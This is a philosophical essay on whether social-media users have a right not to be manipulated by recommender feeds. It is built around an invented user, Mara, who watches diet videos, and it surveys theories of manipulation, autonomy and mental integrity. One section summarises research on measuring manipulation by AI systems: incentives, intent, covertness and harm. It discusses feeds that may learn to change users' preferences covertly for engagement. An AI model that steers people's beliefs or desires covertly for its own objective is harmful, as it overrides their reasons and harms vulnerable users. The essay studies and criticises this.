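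So on this account, not every shelf or feed is manipulative, but whether one is depends on the history of a decision, which users usually can't see. Mixed motives are another difficulty. Many platforms subtract points from news that is probably low-quality, which might reflect some concern for users' reasons and a much larger concern for their viewing time. Klenk holds that an action either is or isn't manipulative, so he would have to say how much concern for users' reasons is enough.

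Klenk answers the worry about breadth by saying that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that the mother with the chocolate has probably done nothing terrible. This makes the definition easier to accept but weakens Mara's case, because she could show that the company manipulates her without showing that it wrongs her. But Klenk thinks that manipulating someone is a moral failing, perhaps a small one, when an honest method would have worked as well and as safely. This would help Mara if the company could have run a decent feed without being indifferent to her reasons.

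### Trying to measure it

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to turn these arguments into something researchers could measure. It proposes four dimensions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each is hard to measure, and the paper doesn't claim that they add up to a definition.

A system has an *incentive* to change someone if that would earn it a higher score in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what the system does, what this affects and what its designers reward. If a path runs from the choice of video, through Mara's interests, to the reward, the system has an incentive to change her interests. Drawing the diagram is difficult because someone has to decide whether Mara's beliefs about food and her desire to be thin are one thing or two, and the software may not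 represent her in either way. Finding an incentive also doesn't prove that the system has acted on it, since the system may have had too little data or training to discover the opportunity.

*Intent* is supposed to fill this gap. Carroll and his co-authors say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve its objective. They aren't claiming that the software has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible. One possible test is to change the system's surroundings and see whether it adapts. If Mara stopped responding to diet videos and the system found another way to have the same influence over her, that would look more like a plan than an accident. But researchers don't agree on how to define intent in software, and some definitions require them to know what a system predicts will happen, which many systems don't store in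 any readable form.

Defining manipulation without reference to intent also causes problems. Many systems occasionally try something at random to see how people respond. One of these trials might be hidden and harmful, and even earn a high score, but it would be odd to call a single random trial manipulation.

*Covertness* is how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change them. Researchers could measure it by asking people, but people may be wrong about how a feed works, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well people understand the system, although its engineers may not fully understand it either. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because a person who knows about an influence either assents to it, which makes it persuasion, or doesn't, which makes it coercion. A teenager nagging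 a parent is a counterexample, because the parent doesn't assent to the nagging but isn't being coerced.

To measure *harm*, researchers have to compare Mara with how she would otherwise have been. They can't just compare her with how she was last year, because people change anyway, often for the better. They could estimate how she would have changed without the recommender, but that could mean with a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's app or no app at all. Even with a good estimate, someone has to judge whether the difference is bad for her. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences and how these may change. For example, Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month. This relies less on a researcher's idea of a good life, but the company has a conflict of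 interest if people want to spend less time there.

Some researchers avoid having to judge harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, software that picks maths exercises to help pupils learn would count as manipulative, because its purpose is to change what they believe about maths. In deciding whether the company wronged Mara, incentives, intent and covertness would matter more than harm, because a company can violate a right without harming anyone.

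Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to deliberately push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings, which suggests that the systems may have learned to favour them. But other explanations are possible, such as publishers producing more clickbait because people click on it. Outsiders could rarely check, because companies kept their systems private and had little to gain from letting anyone demonstrate manipulation.

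### Who owes the duty to Mara

If Pepp and colleagues are right, the manipulator is the algorithm, which can't have duties to Mara. Similarly, a dog can bite someone without having a duty not to bite, and we then ask whether its owner kept it fenced in. Pepp and colleagues say that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing these systems, whatever their individual engineers intended.

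This duty falls naturally to the company because it chooses the objective, can measure the results and can change the weights. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, said in 2017 that its creators knew they were building something that would "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". The duty to take precautions doesn't depend on clearly connecting such a remark to what happened to any particular user, which Klenk doubts we can do.

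Engineers have a smaller duty. One engineer may have built the model that predicts viewing time, another may have set how much that prediction counts in the ranking, and neither may know what the combination does to people like Mara. They can't owe her a guarantee about the whole feed, but they can owe her some care over their own part, including reporting problems they notice and refusing to build something they know will exploit people.

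Advertisers are responsible for what their advertisements say and whom they choose to target. The seller of the meal plan wrongs Mara if he asks the platform to find people who are anxious about their weight and then exploits that anxiety. If he only pays for a place among food videos, he is much less to blame, though his money is part of why the company wants her to keep watching.

The people who post videos can manipulate her too. Klenk notes that competition for attention encourages users to pick cruder or more controversial pictures, often without bad intentions. If a diet presenter swaps an honest picture for a shocking one because it gets more clicks, he meets both of Klenk's conditions. He is responsible for choosing the picture and the company for rewarding that choice through its algorithm, and neither can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

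In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, even if no agent with intentions was involved. On this account, Mara could complain before anyone had worked out whom to blame. But the account can't help show that manipulation violates a right, because we would have to show that she had suffered an injustice before we could say she was manipulated.

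The company's position changes if it learns what its feed is doing. Suppose an employee reports that many people who watch diet videos late at night wish they could stop, and that the weight the algorithm gives to viewing time is part of the cause. The managers read the report and don't change the weight. On Klenk's account they were already manipulating people before the report, so only the degree of blame changes. On Baron's account the manipulation may begin only when they ignore the report, because ignoring a known risk is a standard example of recklessness.

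It is harder to say whether the managers now intend the effect. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt but doesn't intend the pain. Carroll and colleagues describe a test for intent in software, proposed by Henry Ashton, that seems to work at least as well for companies. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The dentist doesn't meet the last condition, since he gains nothing from the pain. The company meets all four if it makes money from the extra viewing.

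The managers might still have a good reason to keep the weight. The report might rest on a handful of complaints, or a lower weight might bury long videos that people value, including ones about recovering from an eating disorder. They would have to investigate to know. If they tried a lower weight, found that people were happier but watched less, and then restored the old weight, they could no longer call what happens to Mara at midnight a side effect that nobody chose.

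## Arguments for and against a right not to be manipulated

A company that manipulates a user violates her right only if she had a claim against being manipulated, and not every bad act violates someone's claim. A millionaire who never gives to charity may be behaving badly, but no particular stranger has a claim to the money. Philosophers have tried to derive a claim against manipulation from people's autonomy, from the respect they owe one another and from their ownership of their own minds. Others doubt that the claim exists, or think the real right protects people from something else.

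### Taking over a person's decisions

The most familiar argument appeals to autonomy, the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them.

1. Each person has a right that others not take over their decisions.
2. To manipulate someone is to take over their decisions.
3. So each person has a right not to be manipulated.

The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes premise 2 in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005). She argues that a manipulator doesn't take away the victim's choice and usually relies on the victim to make one, as Iago needs Othello to make up his own mind. She adds that people manipulate and deceive each other all the time, often harmlessly. In the early weeks of a romance, for example, someone may hide their irritation or wait a day before answering a message. Buss thinks any idea of autonomy that condemns all of this is mistaken.

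One reply is that making a choice isn't enough for autonomy. Joseph Raz held that autonomy also requires independence, meaning freedom from certain kinds of influence by others. A judge may rule on every case herself, but if a corrupt clerk chooses which documents she sees, the clerk is also deciding some of the cases, and she has lost some of her independence.

This answers Buss, but we then need to say which influences compromise a person's independence, because an honest clerk also chooses documents. If the answer is "the manipulative ones", premise 2 becomes true by definition and no longer explains what is wrong with manipulation. The romance example is easier to deal with. People who are dating expect a little concealment, and its effects are mostly small, but most of us would object to a man who invents a dead wife to win sympathy.

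Manipulation can also leave a person with more autonomy than before. A teacher might trick a timid pupil into entering a debating contest that makes her much better at thinking for herself. If premise 1 were about the total autonomy in the pupil's life, the teacher would have done her a service. Defenders of the argument have to say that the right protects each individual decision, just as the right over one's body rules out unwanted surgery even when the surgery would help. Rights often work this way, so the objection doesn't defeat the argument.

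Buss could say that the company leaves Mara in charge of the dozens of choices she makes each evening. But if she is deciding whether to buy the meal plan, and most of what she knows about dieting comes from her feed, then the company has selected most of the information she is relying on, much as the clerk selects documents. The argument is weaker when she is only passing the time, because the only decision the company could then take over is whether she keeps watching.

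### Feeds and the authentic self

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) frames the worry about autonomy in a way that suits feeds better, by asking whether recommender systems help or hinder people in being authentic. On Brown's account, being authentic requires acting on desires one endorses and knowing oneself well enough to tell which those are. The idea of endorsed desires comes from Harry Frankfurt, whose standard example is an addict who wants the drug but wishes he didn't. Such a wish is a meta-preference. Brown's less extreme example is a lawyer who chose the law to please her parents and would rather be a painter.

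Brown objects that current feeds rank mostly by behaviour, which is poor evidence of meta-preferences. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that we can't infer people's preferences from their actions. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting up, who may be enjoying a reward or may be ashamed of having bought another packet. Viewing time is just as hard to interpret, as Mara's diet videos showed. Brown concludes that feeds set people's behaviour against their meta-preferences by design.

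Brown's conclusion goes further than the premises allow. A feed that can't tell what people want will still show some of them the right things. To show that feeds push people in the wrong direction, rather than missing at random, Brown also needs to show that what holds attention is disproportionately what people would rather not watch. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that gives this some support. It let participants set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people evidently use their phones more than they would like. But the ranking of feeds may not be the reason, since messages and games also make phones hard to put down.

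Feeds can help with self-knowledge too. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and seldom thinks about his attraction to men. He notices that much of his feed is for LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he must behave like one of them, and begins to explore that side of himself. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women.

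Hao may have misread his feed. If he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large gay population, his address could explain what he sees. The mistake might do him no harm, since he already knew he was bisexual. A similar mistake does harm Brown's other invented user, Farah. She thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, but her feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women because the system selects them based on the part of London she lives in. She decides that she must still be behaving like a conservative and starts seeing less of her family.

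Mara could make the same mistake as Farah. After a month of diet videos, she might conclude that the app has detected that, deep down, she is unhappy with her body. But the app may have recommended the videos only because women of her age in her town watch them to the end. If she then becomes unhappy with her body, she will have formed a preference by misinterpreting a statistical pattern.

This doesn't yet give Mara a right, and Brown doesn't argue for one. A colleague who brings doughnuts to the office every morning frustrates the meta-preferences of everyone on a diet but violates nobody's rights. The company's conduct would be harder to defend than the colleague's if it could easily find out what people endorse and chose not to. Brown suggests that platforms survey their users, let them use outside ranking services, or let them tell the recommender in ordinary language what they want.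 A platform could also explain what it means by "users like you", which would have helped Farah. Brown admits that many people ignore the controls they already have, and that a user who controlled everything might never find the playlist that surprised Ellie House.

### Using a person's agency

Massimo Renzo agrees with Buss that manipulators need their victims to reason and choose, but he argues that this is what makes manipulation objectionable.

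1. A person's capacity to deliberate and act is theirs to use.
2. A manipulator deliberately makes this capacity work badly, as a means to the manipulator's own goal.
3. Using someone's agency in this way fails to respect them as a person, and so wrongs them.
4. So manipulation wrongs its victim.

A manipulator may be acting for the victim's own good. Suppose that Mara's sister, alarmed by the diet videos, falsely tells Mara that a mutual friend collapsed after fasting. Mara starts eating lunch again and feels better. She drew her own conclusion, but from false evidence her sister gave her. On Renzo's view, the sister has still used Mara's agency as a means, and Mara could be glad she is eating lunch again and still be angry with her sister. The sister only infringed Mara's right, rather than violating it, if the danger was grave enough to justify the lie.

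Premise 3 can't rest on use alone, because people often use each other as means without wronging each other. A passenger uses a taxi driver's skill to get to the station, which is acceptable because the driver understands the arrangement and has agreed to it. But the passenger would wrong the driver by tricking him into thinking the meter was broken, because the driver would then be reasoning from a falsehood towards the passenger's goal.

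The argument doesn't cover cases where the victim reasons well. James used excellent arguments to destroy the faith of his cousin Jacques, but he didn't impair Jacques's capacity to deliberate. Renzo could say that James wronged Jacques by trying to bring about his death. That is surely true, but then the wrong isn't the misuse of Jacques's agency.

Mara's feed resembles both the honest taxi ride and the dishonest one. The company uses her attention as a means to advertising revenue, as a cinema or a newspaper does, which does not insult her if she watches for her own reasons. The company would wrong her in Renzo's sense if it set out to exploit bad responses to her reasons, for example by relying on her worry about her weight to keep her from going to bed. Nobody at the company had such a plan before the employee's report about late-night viewers. Managers who read the report and decide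 that the midnight viewing is worth keeping come much closer to having one.

### Manipulation as theft

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that it is time to recognise a moral right not to be manipulated, but he is more cautious about a legal right. Part of his argument compares manipulation to theft. Taking what belongs to people is theft, whether the thief uses force, lies or some other trick. Some manipulators use such tricks to take people's money or time, so Sunstein concludes that they are thieves and that the law should treat them as such. His examples are hidden terms and schemes that enrol people automatically and then take their money and time.

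The comparison with theft is convincing when money changes hands. If the seller of the meal plan offers Mara a free week and hides the monthly charge in a paragraph she is unlikely to read, he has done something much like taking the money from her purse. It is less clear that anyone can steal time. If a neighbour talks to Mara for an hour, she loses that hour, but she wouldn't call him a thief. An app is different because the company sells her attention to advertisers, so it gains something from the hour she loses.

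Autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, works a little like automatic enrolment because both rely on people doing nothing. But Mara can see the next video starting and stop it, while a hidden charge from automatic enrolment may run for a year before she finds it. A defender of the comparison would have to show that autoplay still leads her to watch for hours longer than she would have chosen.

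The theft argument doesn't apply to manipulation that takes neither money nor time from the victim, such as influence that changes what Mara thinks of her body. It also depends on the victim already having a right to what was taken, so the violation of property rights may fully explain the wrong. Sophie Gibert argues that whenever manipulation wrongs someone, some right other than a right not to be manipulated explains why.

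Sunstein is cautious about a legal right because manipulation is hard to define. A statute against "manipulation" in general would be vague, because people couldn't tell in advance what it forbade, and it could easily be too broad. A definition strict enough to cover subtle manipulation might also cover ordinary self-presentation, such as wearing a suit to a job interview. Sunstein would rather start by banning the most egregious practices one by one. An imprecise definition is less of a problem for a moral right. People have a right not to be treated cruelly, for example, even though we have no exact definition of cruelty.

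### A right against mental interference

In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, modelled on the right not to be touched by strangers. He thinks this right, rather than a right against manipulation, is the one worth defending. He gives two arguments for it, one based on cases and the other on self-ownership.

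Douglas (2024) sets out the argument from cases in detail in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*. In his example, your housemate Lucien has been gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. One night, while he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain. His mood lifts for a week, and there are no other effects. Douglas thinks you have wronged Lucien and asks in what way.

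You gave Lucien no chance to refuse, but that can't fully explain why the act seems wrong. If you compliment a stranger on his outfit, you change his mood without asking, and he has no complaint. Lucien must have some deeper right that made his permission necessary. Douglas looks for that right by changing the story to rule out possible explanations one by one, while the act still seems wrong.

| Variant | What is different | Explanation it removes |
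|---|---|---|
| *Tumour* | A brain tumour fixes Lucien's gloom at a level he can't change | You reduced his control over his mood |
| *Spiked Coffee* | A barista has been drugging him, and the drug causes all the gloom | You made his mood less independent of other people |
| *Dream Modulation* | The drug makes him gloomy only in dreams he never remembers | You interfered with his autonomous or rational thought |
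| *Mentally Inert Neuromodulation* | The current changes his brain just as much but has no effect on his mind | You wronged him only by interfering with his body |

In the last variant, a current runs through Lucien's brain while he sleeps, but nothing happens in his mind. This still seems wrong, but Douglas finds it less serious than changing the dream, or at least wrong in a different way. Something about changing the dream must therefore account for the difference, and Douglas concludes that Lucien has a right against mental interference.

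If the argument works, it undercuts the popular idea that the right is simply part of autonomy, because Lucien in *Tumour* had no control over his own mind to lose. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) quotes several writers who define mental integrity as this kind of control, including Lavazza, who speaks of a person's "mastery" of their mental states.

An inference to the best explanation is only as strong as the set of rival explanations it considers, and Douglas's later cases are far from ordinary life. Readers may feel sure about the original case, *Spiked Coffee*, but have no firm view about one in which a barista causes gloom in a dream that nobody remembers. Douglas claims only that Lucien is wronged "at least mildly" in that case. Someone who doesn't share that intuition can accept only *Spiked Coffee* and say that the right protects autonomous or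 rational thought. That right would be narrower and more closely tied to Buss's dispute.

*Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) offers a more everyday comparison. A well-meaning barista slips a mild antidepressant into a sad customer's coffee, or a mild asthma drug into a wheezy customer's. Both customers have swallowed a drug they didn't ask for, but the antidepressant seems worse, and many readers will agree.

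The argument from self-ownership is shorter.

1. Each person owns themselves.
2. A person's mind is part of that self, or closely bound up with it.
3. Owners have a right that others not interfere with what they own.
4. So each person has a right that others not interfere with their mind.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, and as Douglas and Forsberg note, most current theories give the mind a more central place in the self than the body. Premise 1 is more divisive. Robert Nozick used self-ownership to argue that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, and readers who reject that conclusion may not want to accept the premise. The argument also leaves open what counts as interference. A homeowner can stop a neighbour from walking through her kitchen but not from painting his own house orange, even if she has to look at it every day. To apply the argument to recommender systems, we need to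 know which of these a feed more closely resembles.

### How far the right reaches into a feed

Douglas (2024) starts with interventions that change the mind by purely physical means, because these are the clearest cases, but acknowledges that the right probably extends further. If you brightened Lucien's dream by playing a buzzing sound that he unconsciously associates with good news, no current would pass through his brain, but you would still seem to have interfered with his mind. It is difficult to count the buzzing sound as a violation of the right without also counting a woman's wearing perfume on a date.

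The right described in *Protecting Minds* protects against actions that significantly alter a person's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the change, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's summary, *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026). Telling someone that rain is forecast changes a belief through a process that responds to evidence, whereas a drug would change it regardless of the weather. Besides drugs and brain stimulation, Douglas includes subliminal imagery and conditioning, such as the loot boxes in computer games, which hold random prizes and train players to keep opening them.

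In *New Book*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's post announcing Douglas's book, Douglas says that the right likely covers a video platform that uses subliminal images to make people like certain products. *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece on another blog, adds that some familiar kinds of online influence also wrong us. *Ethics of Behavioural Influence and Prediction*, the Institute's description of the research project behind the book, lists "bottomless newsfeeds" among influences that bypass a person's capacity to respond to reasons. In an earlier chapter on legal rights, Douglas and Forsberg suggested that such feeds might infringe a right to mental integrity if we understand it broadly, but they deliberately left open whether the law should recognise such a right. These remarks concern endless scrolling and random rewards, not ranking by predicted response. Whether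 the right covers that kind of ranking depends on how a particular ranking changes people.

For Mara, this means looking at how she came to want to diet. If she listened to the presenters, weighed what they said and was convinced, the process was sensitive to reasons, even if the reasons were poor, and she has no complaint under this right. But the change may have come from repetition, or from the small thrill of finding an especially dramatic transformation after five dull videos, which is roughly how a loot box works. In that case, she would have come to want to diet whether or not she had any reason to lose weight. Most likely both processes played a part, and nobody has explained how to work out how much each contributed to her desire.

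The change must also be significant. Douglas thinks the seriousness of an interference may depend on how important the affected mental state is. A state can be important because many others depend on it, like a scientist's trust in experiments, or because the person cares about it, like an attachment to a friend who died long ago. A passing wish to see one more video is trivial by either measure, but Mara's thinking about her weight whenever she sits down to eat might not be, if it starts to affect her friendships and her idea of herself.

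Suppose you slip someone a mood-boosting drug, and their better mood leads them to develop a passion for model trains. Douglas also leaves open whether the passion adds to the size of your interference, or only the change in mood does. The same question applies to Mara's feed, since the company may have directly changed only what catches her eye, which then led to her dieting.

A feed also makes many small changes, each perhaps too slight to count. If a single video has to cross the threshold, the company may never infringe the right. But if a passenger tapped a stranger on the shoulder every minute from London to Edinburgh, we would judge the taps together, even though one tap is trivial. By the same reasoning, Mara could complain about the month as a whole.

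This right has some advantages for Mara over a right against manipulation. Douglas avoids the latter because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and because it may be too varied for one right to cover. The summary of the new right also doesn't mention intent, so showing that nobody meant to make Mara diet wouldn't be enough to clear the company. However, the new right doesn't cover some manipulators, such as James, who gave Jacques arguments that Jacques responded to as reasons.

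### Superfluous and too demanding

The medical ethics scholars Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel raise two objections to a right to mental integrity. They think it would be superfluous, because more familiar rights and wrongs already cover the same cases, and too demanding, because we have no general duty to avoid influencing other people's minds or guessing what is in them.

Douglas partly answers the charge that the right is superfluous. Two rights can protect the same thing from different kinds of treatment. Burning your copy of a novel violates your property right in the paper, while plagiarising it violates the author's right in the text. Similarly, a change to someone's brain might be too slight to count as bodily interference and still produce a large change in their mind, so a right over one's body doesn't make a right over one's mind redundant. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel could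 still say that deception, invasion of privacy and harm account for the rest of what is wrong with manipulation.

The objection that a right not to be manipulated is too demanding has some force, particularly when applied to feeds. A friend who talks enthusiastically about sourdough may make Mara want to bake it partly through his charm, which isn't a reason to bake. If her right prohibits this kind of influence, nearly everyone she knows violates it.

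Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* answers both objections by comparing the mind with other things that have integrity, such as a body, a territory or a set of data. In each case, Aas argues, we protect a boundary so that the system inside it stays integrated. The right isn't superfluous, because the mind's boundary differs from those that define our rights over our bodies, our selves or our lives. The right also needn't forbid charm, because not everyone who crosses the mind's boundary without permission is a trespasser.

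The reply shows that a right to mental integrity could avoid both objections, but it doesn't yet establish which crossings are trespasses. Aas claims only that we may well need such a right, despite its many difficulties. In Mara's case, the comparison suggests asking whether the feed has made her mind less integrated. If she now believes that her weight is fine, wants to be thinner and skips lunch while disapproving of herself for doing so, her beliefs, desires and actions no longer fit together. If a video instead led her to a new hobby that fits in with the rest of her life, its influence would be like the sourdough friend's.

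### Whether manipulation is ever the wrong

Gibert (2023) argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* that manipulation does not wrong people in its own right, but only when, and because, it infringes some other right they have against interference. In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) describes this view and the cases behind it, and argues against it.

Gibert thinks that someone can manipulate a person without wronging them. For example, a saleswoman might show a customer the suits first, so that the jumpers and ties look cheap afterwards and he pays more for them. A negotiator might flatter a man, knowing that he is vain, or a basketball player might taunt an opponent for playing safe until he starts trying risky shots. All three make someone reason worse in order to get what they want, which is manipulation on most accounts. The negotiator would wrong the man, however,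 by bringing up sensitive facts about him to shame him into a bad deal.

The argument is that if manipulation were wrong in itself, the saleswoman and the others would need a special excuse or owe somebody an apology. They don't, so when manipulation is wrong, something else must make it wrong. Gibert also includes a police negotiator who gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, since nobody thinks she should apologise afterwards.

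Parmer gives a good answer about the hostage-taker. The police won't apologise for locking him up any more than for manipulating him, but locking people up is still wrong by default, meaning wrong unless something special makes it acceptable. The hostage-taker has forfeited his right not to be locked up, and he may have forfeited a right not to be manipulated in the same way.

Parmer argues that the other cases are less innocent than they look. Some writers on negotiation think that the parties should avoid bluffing and look for terms that suit everyone. Rugby referees can penalise players for faking an injury, and fans often criticise athletes for taunting. Even where we accept such tactics, the conventions of the activity may explain why. We accept knockouts in boxing, for example, but that doesn't make it generally acceptable to knock people out.

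Gibert replies that if the players had given up their right not to be manipulated, any manipulation should be allowed, but shaming someone with his secrets isn't. Parmer answers that people give up one right at a time. If I invite you into my house, I can't complain that you are trespassing, but I can still complain if you break down the door. Similarly, the man whose secrets come out in the negotiation can object that his opponent invaded his privacy, but not that she manipulated him.

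This works better for boxing than for shopping. Boxers know they are in a fight, but it is odd to say that a customer who came in for a jumper joined a contest with the saleswoman and so gave up a right. Parmer treats sales as a kind of business negotiation. If that is wrong, a defender of the right has to say that the saleswoman wrongs the customer, perhaps very slightly. Many people who have been talked into paying too much will find that believable. Mara's position is closer to the customer's, because she opened the app to relax and nobody told her she was in a contest.

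Parmer also objects to Gibert's treatment of a case in which Molly wants to date Tom. She tells him, truthfully, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping that Tom, who is short, will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert agrees that Molly wrongs Tom, and explains the wrong as a violation of his right not to be misled. Parmer finds this suspiciously convenient, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have, and can add a new one whenever a case requires it. It would also be surprising if people had a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated, given how similar the two are. Gibert would also have to explain why "you manipulated me" sounds like a complaint in itself if it never is one.

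Renzo's account suggests a different criticism of Gibert. If manipulators wrong people by turning their agency into a tool, Gibert has the explanation backwards. Molly wrongs Tom by getting him to reason his way out of a chance he wanted, and the misleading remark is only her means of doing so. The saleswoman is a difficult case for Renzo, who must say either that she also wrongs the customer or that the order of the racks doesn't really make him respond badly to his reasons.

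On Gibert's view, Mara should stop arguing about manipulation and look for some other right that the company has infringed. If the company told her that it ranks posts by what she cares about, when it mostly ranks them by how long she will watch, a right against deception would apply. The same right would apply if a presenter's "after" photograph showed a different woman. If Sunstein is right about hidden charges, her property right covers the subscription to the meal plan. Gibert could also add Douglas's right against mental interference. The two would then agree about most of what happens to Mara, although Douglas doesn't describe it as manipulation.

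Gibert's argument would not cover some evenings. One example is the night when Mara saw 18 accurate videos about weight and none about sleep. If nobody deceived her, she spent no money, and she weighed everything the presenters said, Gibert could object only by appealing to a right over one's attention, and would then have to explain why shop windows and church bells don't infringe it.

A right over personal data would apply more broadly than the others, because the ranking can't work without the record of what Mara watches. That record may include things she wouldn't tell a friend, such as how long she looked at a stranger's stomach at one in the morning. The company worked out her worries from this record, which she never meant to create, whereas a shrewd shopkeeper who guessed them from the way she talks would have used nothing of hers. Whether the company had her permission to use the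 record this way depends on what she agreed to when she signed up.

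## Consent, awareness and what counts as a violation in a feed

When Mara signed up, she ticked a box to accept the company's terms. If that tick permitted everything the company has done to her since, her complaint fails, whatever manipulation turns out to be. But we need to know about more than her consent. We can turn the arguments about rights into five questions to ask about a feed.

1. Does it significantly change what the user thinks, wants or does?
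2. Does it work regardless of the user's reasons?
3. Did the user validly consent?
4. Is someone responsible?
5. Do they have a sufficient justification?

On Douglas's account, the company infringes Mara's right if it significantly changes her mind, regardless of her reasons and without her consent. The infringement is a violation unless the company can justify it.

### Applying the questions

Douglas thinks some effects on the body are too small to infringe a person's right over it, such as photons striking the retinas when someone turns on a light, or arm hairs quivering when someone waves a hand nearby. He assumes that the mind has a similar threshold, though it is hard to say where it lies. In *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*, Keese and Leiser (2024) suggest considering how significant the affected thought is, how often the influence occurs and how long it lasts. Their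 test, designed for the legal right to freedom of thought, also includes whether the influence is concealed and whether it targets a vulnerability.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) quantifies this by comparing how a person's preferences develop under a system with how they would have developed under some baseline, then limiting the gap at each step and in total. Suppose we could score Mara's wish to diet from 0 to 10. Over four weeks of her ranked feed it goes 2, 3, 5, 7, and with a chronological feed it would have gone 2, 2, 2, 3. The weekly gaps are 0, 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8. A weekly limit of 2 would stop the company in the third week, and a total limit of 5 would stop it in the fourth. The method measures the size of a change but not its importance, so a sudden love of folk music could produce the same numbers as a sudden fear of bread. The result also depends on the baseline.

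We can test whether an influence works regardless of reasons by imagining that the reasons were different. Suppose Mara had been dangerously underweight. If the same month of videos would still have made her want to diet, they did not work by showing her reasons to lose weight. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) defines the right itself as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons.

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) adds that an autonomous person's reasons must also fit with their commitments and plans. Graff imagines Alice, who scrolls through photos of her friends at parties and grows unhappy about her evenings at home. The algorithm then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, because it has learned that people like her click on these advertisements after seeing such photos. She buys two tickets to see a band she vaguely enjoys. Wanting a night out is a good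 reason to buy a ticket, but if Alice had set aside her evenings to finish a novel, the purchase would fit badly with what she cares about. This condition shouldn't be too strict, because people sometimes discover what they care about by doing something out of character.

Graff also gives a useful account of responsibility, which avoids the dispute about intention by treating the wrong as a form of negligence. On this account, online influence is wrong by default if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. If Alice's friend Brandon invites her to the concert while she is feeling low, he does nothing wrong because he couldn't have known of the risk, whereas the company that runs her feed knew or should have known. As it stands, this standard is too broad, because a novelist would also do wrong by ending every chapter on a cliffhanger if she could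 predict that some readers would stay up too late. We would also have to ask how large the risk is and how easily the influencer could reduce it.

Strong enough considerations can override Douglas's right, as the blizzard overrode the cabin owner's. But lawyers usually treat freedom of thought as absolute. *Enslaving Minds* says this is hard to reconcile with a ban on manipulation, since manipulation is sometimes justified. A company that appeals to some benefit should at least have to show that it couldn't have achieved the benefit openly. If it could have offered recovery videos to a user with an eating disorder and told her why, it has little excuse for steering her toward them in secret.

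The main theories require different elements.

| Theory | Significant change? | Failure to respond well to reasons? | Hidden? | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No | Must exploit a weakness in deciding | Yes | Intention |
| Noggle (1996) | No | An attempt to cause one is enough | No | Intention |
| Renzo | No | Yes | No | Intention |
| Klenk | No | No, if the influencer is indifferent to reasons | No | An aim or function |
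| Douglas | Yes | Yes | No | None specified |
| Graff | A predictable risk is enough | A risk of this, or of a clash with one's plans | No | Negligence |

Gibert would instead ask which other right the company infringed, such as a right against deception. Consent is not in the table because it can defeat a complaint under any of these theories. Even hidden influence can be acceptable if the person agreed to it in advance, as the audience at a magic show does.

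### What Mara agreed to

In *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?*, Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025) note that people discuss consent much less often for psychological interventions than for medical ones. The medical standard is still a good place to start. It requires that a patient be capable of making the decision, understand what they are consenting to, and consent freely.

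Companies and researchers have sometimes relied on weak evidence of consent. The researchers who ran Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions treated acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. But ticking a box mostly shows that someone wanted to use the app. It may create a binding contract without giving moral permission. Faraoni, who studied English and Italian law, argues that contract law treats a person's motive for agreeing as irrelevant, and so misses manipulation that affects a decision without deceiving anyone.

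The company could reply that everybody knows feeds are personalised. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* argues that we consent, often implicitly, to many everyday influences, such as news, advertising and conversation, because we are generally aware of them. It contrasts these with influences that work below awareness. Mara's feed falls between the two, since she knows that software selects the videos but not how.

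A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding its chemistry, as long as she knows what it will do to her and what could go wrong. Similarly, Mara can consent to a personalised feed without knowing that the formula multiplies her expected viewing time by 0.1. But she would need to know that the company may show her more of something because worry keeps her watching, and that a month of this could change what she worries about. If she would have refused on learning this, her agreement to a personalised feed doesn't cover it. Knowing about an influence also isn't the same as accepting it, just as passengers who know that pickpockets work on the metro haven't agreed to be robbed.

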